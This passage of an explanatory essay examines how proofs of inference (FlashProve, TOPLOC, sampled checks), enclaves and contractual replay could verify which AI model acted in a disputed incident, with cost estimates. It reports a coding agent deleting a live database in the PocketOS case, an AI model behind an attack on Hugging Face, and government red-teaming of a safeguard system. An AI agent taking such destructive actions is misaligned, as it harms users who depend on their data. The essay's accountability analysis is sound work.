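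FlashProve's most quoted result is 110 tokens per second on one H100. 孙 (2026) explains this number most fully, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. FlashProve proved a batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in about 223 seconds, which comes to 110 tokens per second if prompt tokens are counted. But in the main test, each proof confirmed only one output token, the first after the prompt, so FlashProve confirmed an output token about every nine seconds.

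The researchers also tried checking every token of a reply, which took no measurable extra time. The speed of 110 tokens per second is real, but it counts every token the system processes. Counting only the reply tokens it checks, the rate was 39.1 per second.

This is still a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof that took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable, but the difference in proof size doesn't depend on the machine.

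FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time (time on the chips that run AI models) as ordinary software for the same requests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only the stage in which a model reads text. Writing takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio would probably be lower for an agent that writes a lot.

### The cost of proving a million tokens

If FlashProve could handle an agent's transcript of a million tokens at these speeds, the work would come to this:

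| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proofs | 1,000,000 ÷ 1,024 | 977 |
| GPU time, counting every token | 1,000,000 ÷ 110 per second | 2.5 hours |
| GPU time, if the model wrote all million tokens | 1,000,000 ÷ 39.1 per second | 7.1 hours |
| Size of the proofs | 977 × 18.78 megabytes | 18.3 gigabytes |
| Time to check them | 977 × 17 seconds | 4.6 hours |

If an H100 costs about $3 an hour, that is between $8 and $21. A developer couldn't afford that overhead on everything its models write, but it is trivial for one disputed incident.

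However, FlashProve can't do this yet, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context. Each of the 977 proofs would cover a piece of the transcript as if nothing had come before it, but the agent was working from its instructions, the user's request and many earlier steps. A coding agent's standing instructions alone can exceed 1,024 tokens. According to noze, a start-up called Attestable announced a system in August with a limit of 16,000 tokens. That would be enough for a short run.

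If the limit rose far enough, an investigator would seldom need a proof of the whole transcript. In the PocketOS case, one step produced the deletion command. If the model had 50,000 tokens of context at that point, proving that step would take about 47 minutes at FlashProve's single-request speed of 17.6 tokens per second. The actual time would be longer because models do more work per token in a longer context.

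Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) also notes that FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and only covers models that always choose the highest-scoring token. Commercial models usually round differently and choose tokens partly at random, so a developer might be unable to prove that its model produced an output even when it did. To avoid this, the developer would have to serve customers the same version it uses for proofs and record the random seed for each reply.

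A developer would also have to reveal the model's architecture, which, according to 孙, the proof does not hide. It does hide the weights, the intermediate numbers and the parts of the model that ran. Meta has published Llama 4 Maverick's architecture, so a proof about that model would reveal nothing new. But OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish even the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, so it might well refuse to reveal the whole design of a newer model to settle a claim over a lost database.

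The checking software must also be correct. Anthropic's team stated the main guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. FlashProve includes a slow checker written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. A court's expert could use the slow checker for a single disputed step.

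Finally, a proof doesn't show when the model ran. A proof made in June shows that these weights turn this input into this output, but the developer could have arranged that the day before. To show that this was the exchange that took place in April, the developer must also have filed commitments to the weights and the log by then.

### Cheaper checks

The most common fraud would be for a provider to routinely replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Catching this doesn't require a complete proof of every answer.

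TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes a fingerprint of the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The provider stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens the model generates. Later, a checker runs the same model on the same text and compares its activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. Fingerprints for a million tokens would be about 8 megabytes, compared with 18.3 gigabytes for FlashProve proofs. The checker needs the weights, so the method suits open models. For a closed model, the check would have to take place in an enclave or on the developer's premises, with someone the other side trusts.

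Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the full proof with samples. The provider commits to the intermediate numbers of a run, and the checker asks to see a few of them, chosen at random. If a fraction f of the places a checker might look would reveal cheating, the chance that k checks catch it is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

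With f at 5%, 60 random checks succeed 95% of the time, so they would soon catch a provider that swaps models for many customers. But if someone altered a single step in a run of 10,000, 60 random checks would have only a 0.6% chance of finding it, and an incident often depends on a single step. An investigator who knows which step is in dispute can ask for that one instead, as long as the provider committed to it at the time. Each check also reveals a few of the model's internal numbers, but far too few to reconstruct the model.

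*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a company run a model without reading the customer's prompt. These methods suit a company that hosts someone else's model, but they would be a problem for incident records because the host would have no readable transcript to hand over.

Each approach leaves the checker dependent on something:

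| Method | What the checker gets | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | A certificate and the agreed results | The chipmaker, the hardware and the agreed code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof tied to a commitment | The cryptography and the checking software |
| TOPLOC | Stored fingerprints to compare with a new run | Whoever holds the weights and does the new run |
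| Random samples | A few internal numbers | That other models would give visibly different numbers, and that the samples include the altered part |

With any of them, someone also has to confirm that the model is the one the developer released under that name. The simplest way is for the developer to publish the commitment on the day of release.

### What this can add to a finding of fault

A proof of the model's identity can rule out the possibility that a different model was used. If PocketOS believed that Cursor had quietly used a cheaper model, a proof that Opus 4.6 had handled the request would settle the question. Nobody has suggested that Cursor swapped models, and ordinary billing records would probably be enough to check. Swapped models are a more realistic worry when a request passes through a routing service, or when an attacker may have broken into the server.

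Such a proof confirms that the model's arithmetic was correct, but it does not explain why an agent acted as it did. The arithmetic can be correct even when the agent deletes a database.

Replay is more useful for judging fault, because it measures how often the failure happens. If an agent deletes live data in 1% of reruns of an ordinary task, a developer that tried the task 300 times before release would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, so a court could reasonably call the failure foreseeable. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same 300 tests would have had only a 3% chance of revealing a deletion. The developer can fairly reply that the investigator knows which situation to test, while its own staff had to choose among thousands. Replay also can't show what the developer knew at the time.

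Proofs might sometimes help a company show that it took care. According to 孙, Anthropic suggests that a provider could prove that a model had used at least a million tokens to look for flaws in a piece of software and found none. A company could use such a proof to defend itself if it were accused of releasing code without checking it. But the proof would be equally valid if the search had been badly directed, so a court would still want to read the model's instructions.

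### Access under contract

A contract can cover most of this. The developer gives the investigator access to the right version of the model through an ordinary interface, promises not to change it during the tests, and agrees to a penalty if it does. The weights never leave the developer's servers. The model runs with its full context and normal arithmetic, and nobody has to build a secure enclave.

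Developers have already accepted similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers several early versions of its system for detecting attempts to get around its models' rules. The testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic put the system into use. A developer would normally guard such a system closely, but the agreements let outsiders attack it without Anthropic having to publish how it works.

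One objection to testing a model without seeing its weights is that the investigator has to take the developer's word that it is the model involved in the incident. A developer facing a large claim could connect a corrected version instead. The investigator can partly check for this by rerunning the original inputs first. If the agent never repeats the failure in several hundred attempts, either the failure was very rare or the model has changed. Substitution would be even riskier if the developer had published a commitment at release, because a court could later order it to prove that the model matches, in an enclave if necessary. That possibility may be enough to deter most developers.

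Enclaves are more useful when the developer and the investigator are competitors, or when the model is too dangerous for outsiders to use freely. The internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face might be that dangerous. But OpenAI had encrypted it by the time METR arrived, and a contract or court order requiring OpenAI to restore it would have helped the investigators more than any proof about it.

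An investigator for PocketOS could start replaying the incident without a contract if Anthropic still offers Opus 4.6 to paying customers, but would need the full inputs from Cursor. If the context was 100,000 tokens long when the deletion happened, 400 reruns of that step would use 40 million tokens, or about $200 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The investigator wouldn't see the raw reasoning and could lose access at any time, because companies regularly retire old models. A duty to keep a model available for replay after a serious incident would therefore help more claimants than faster proofs would.
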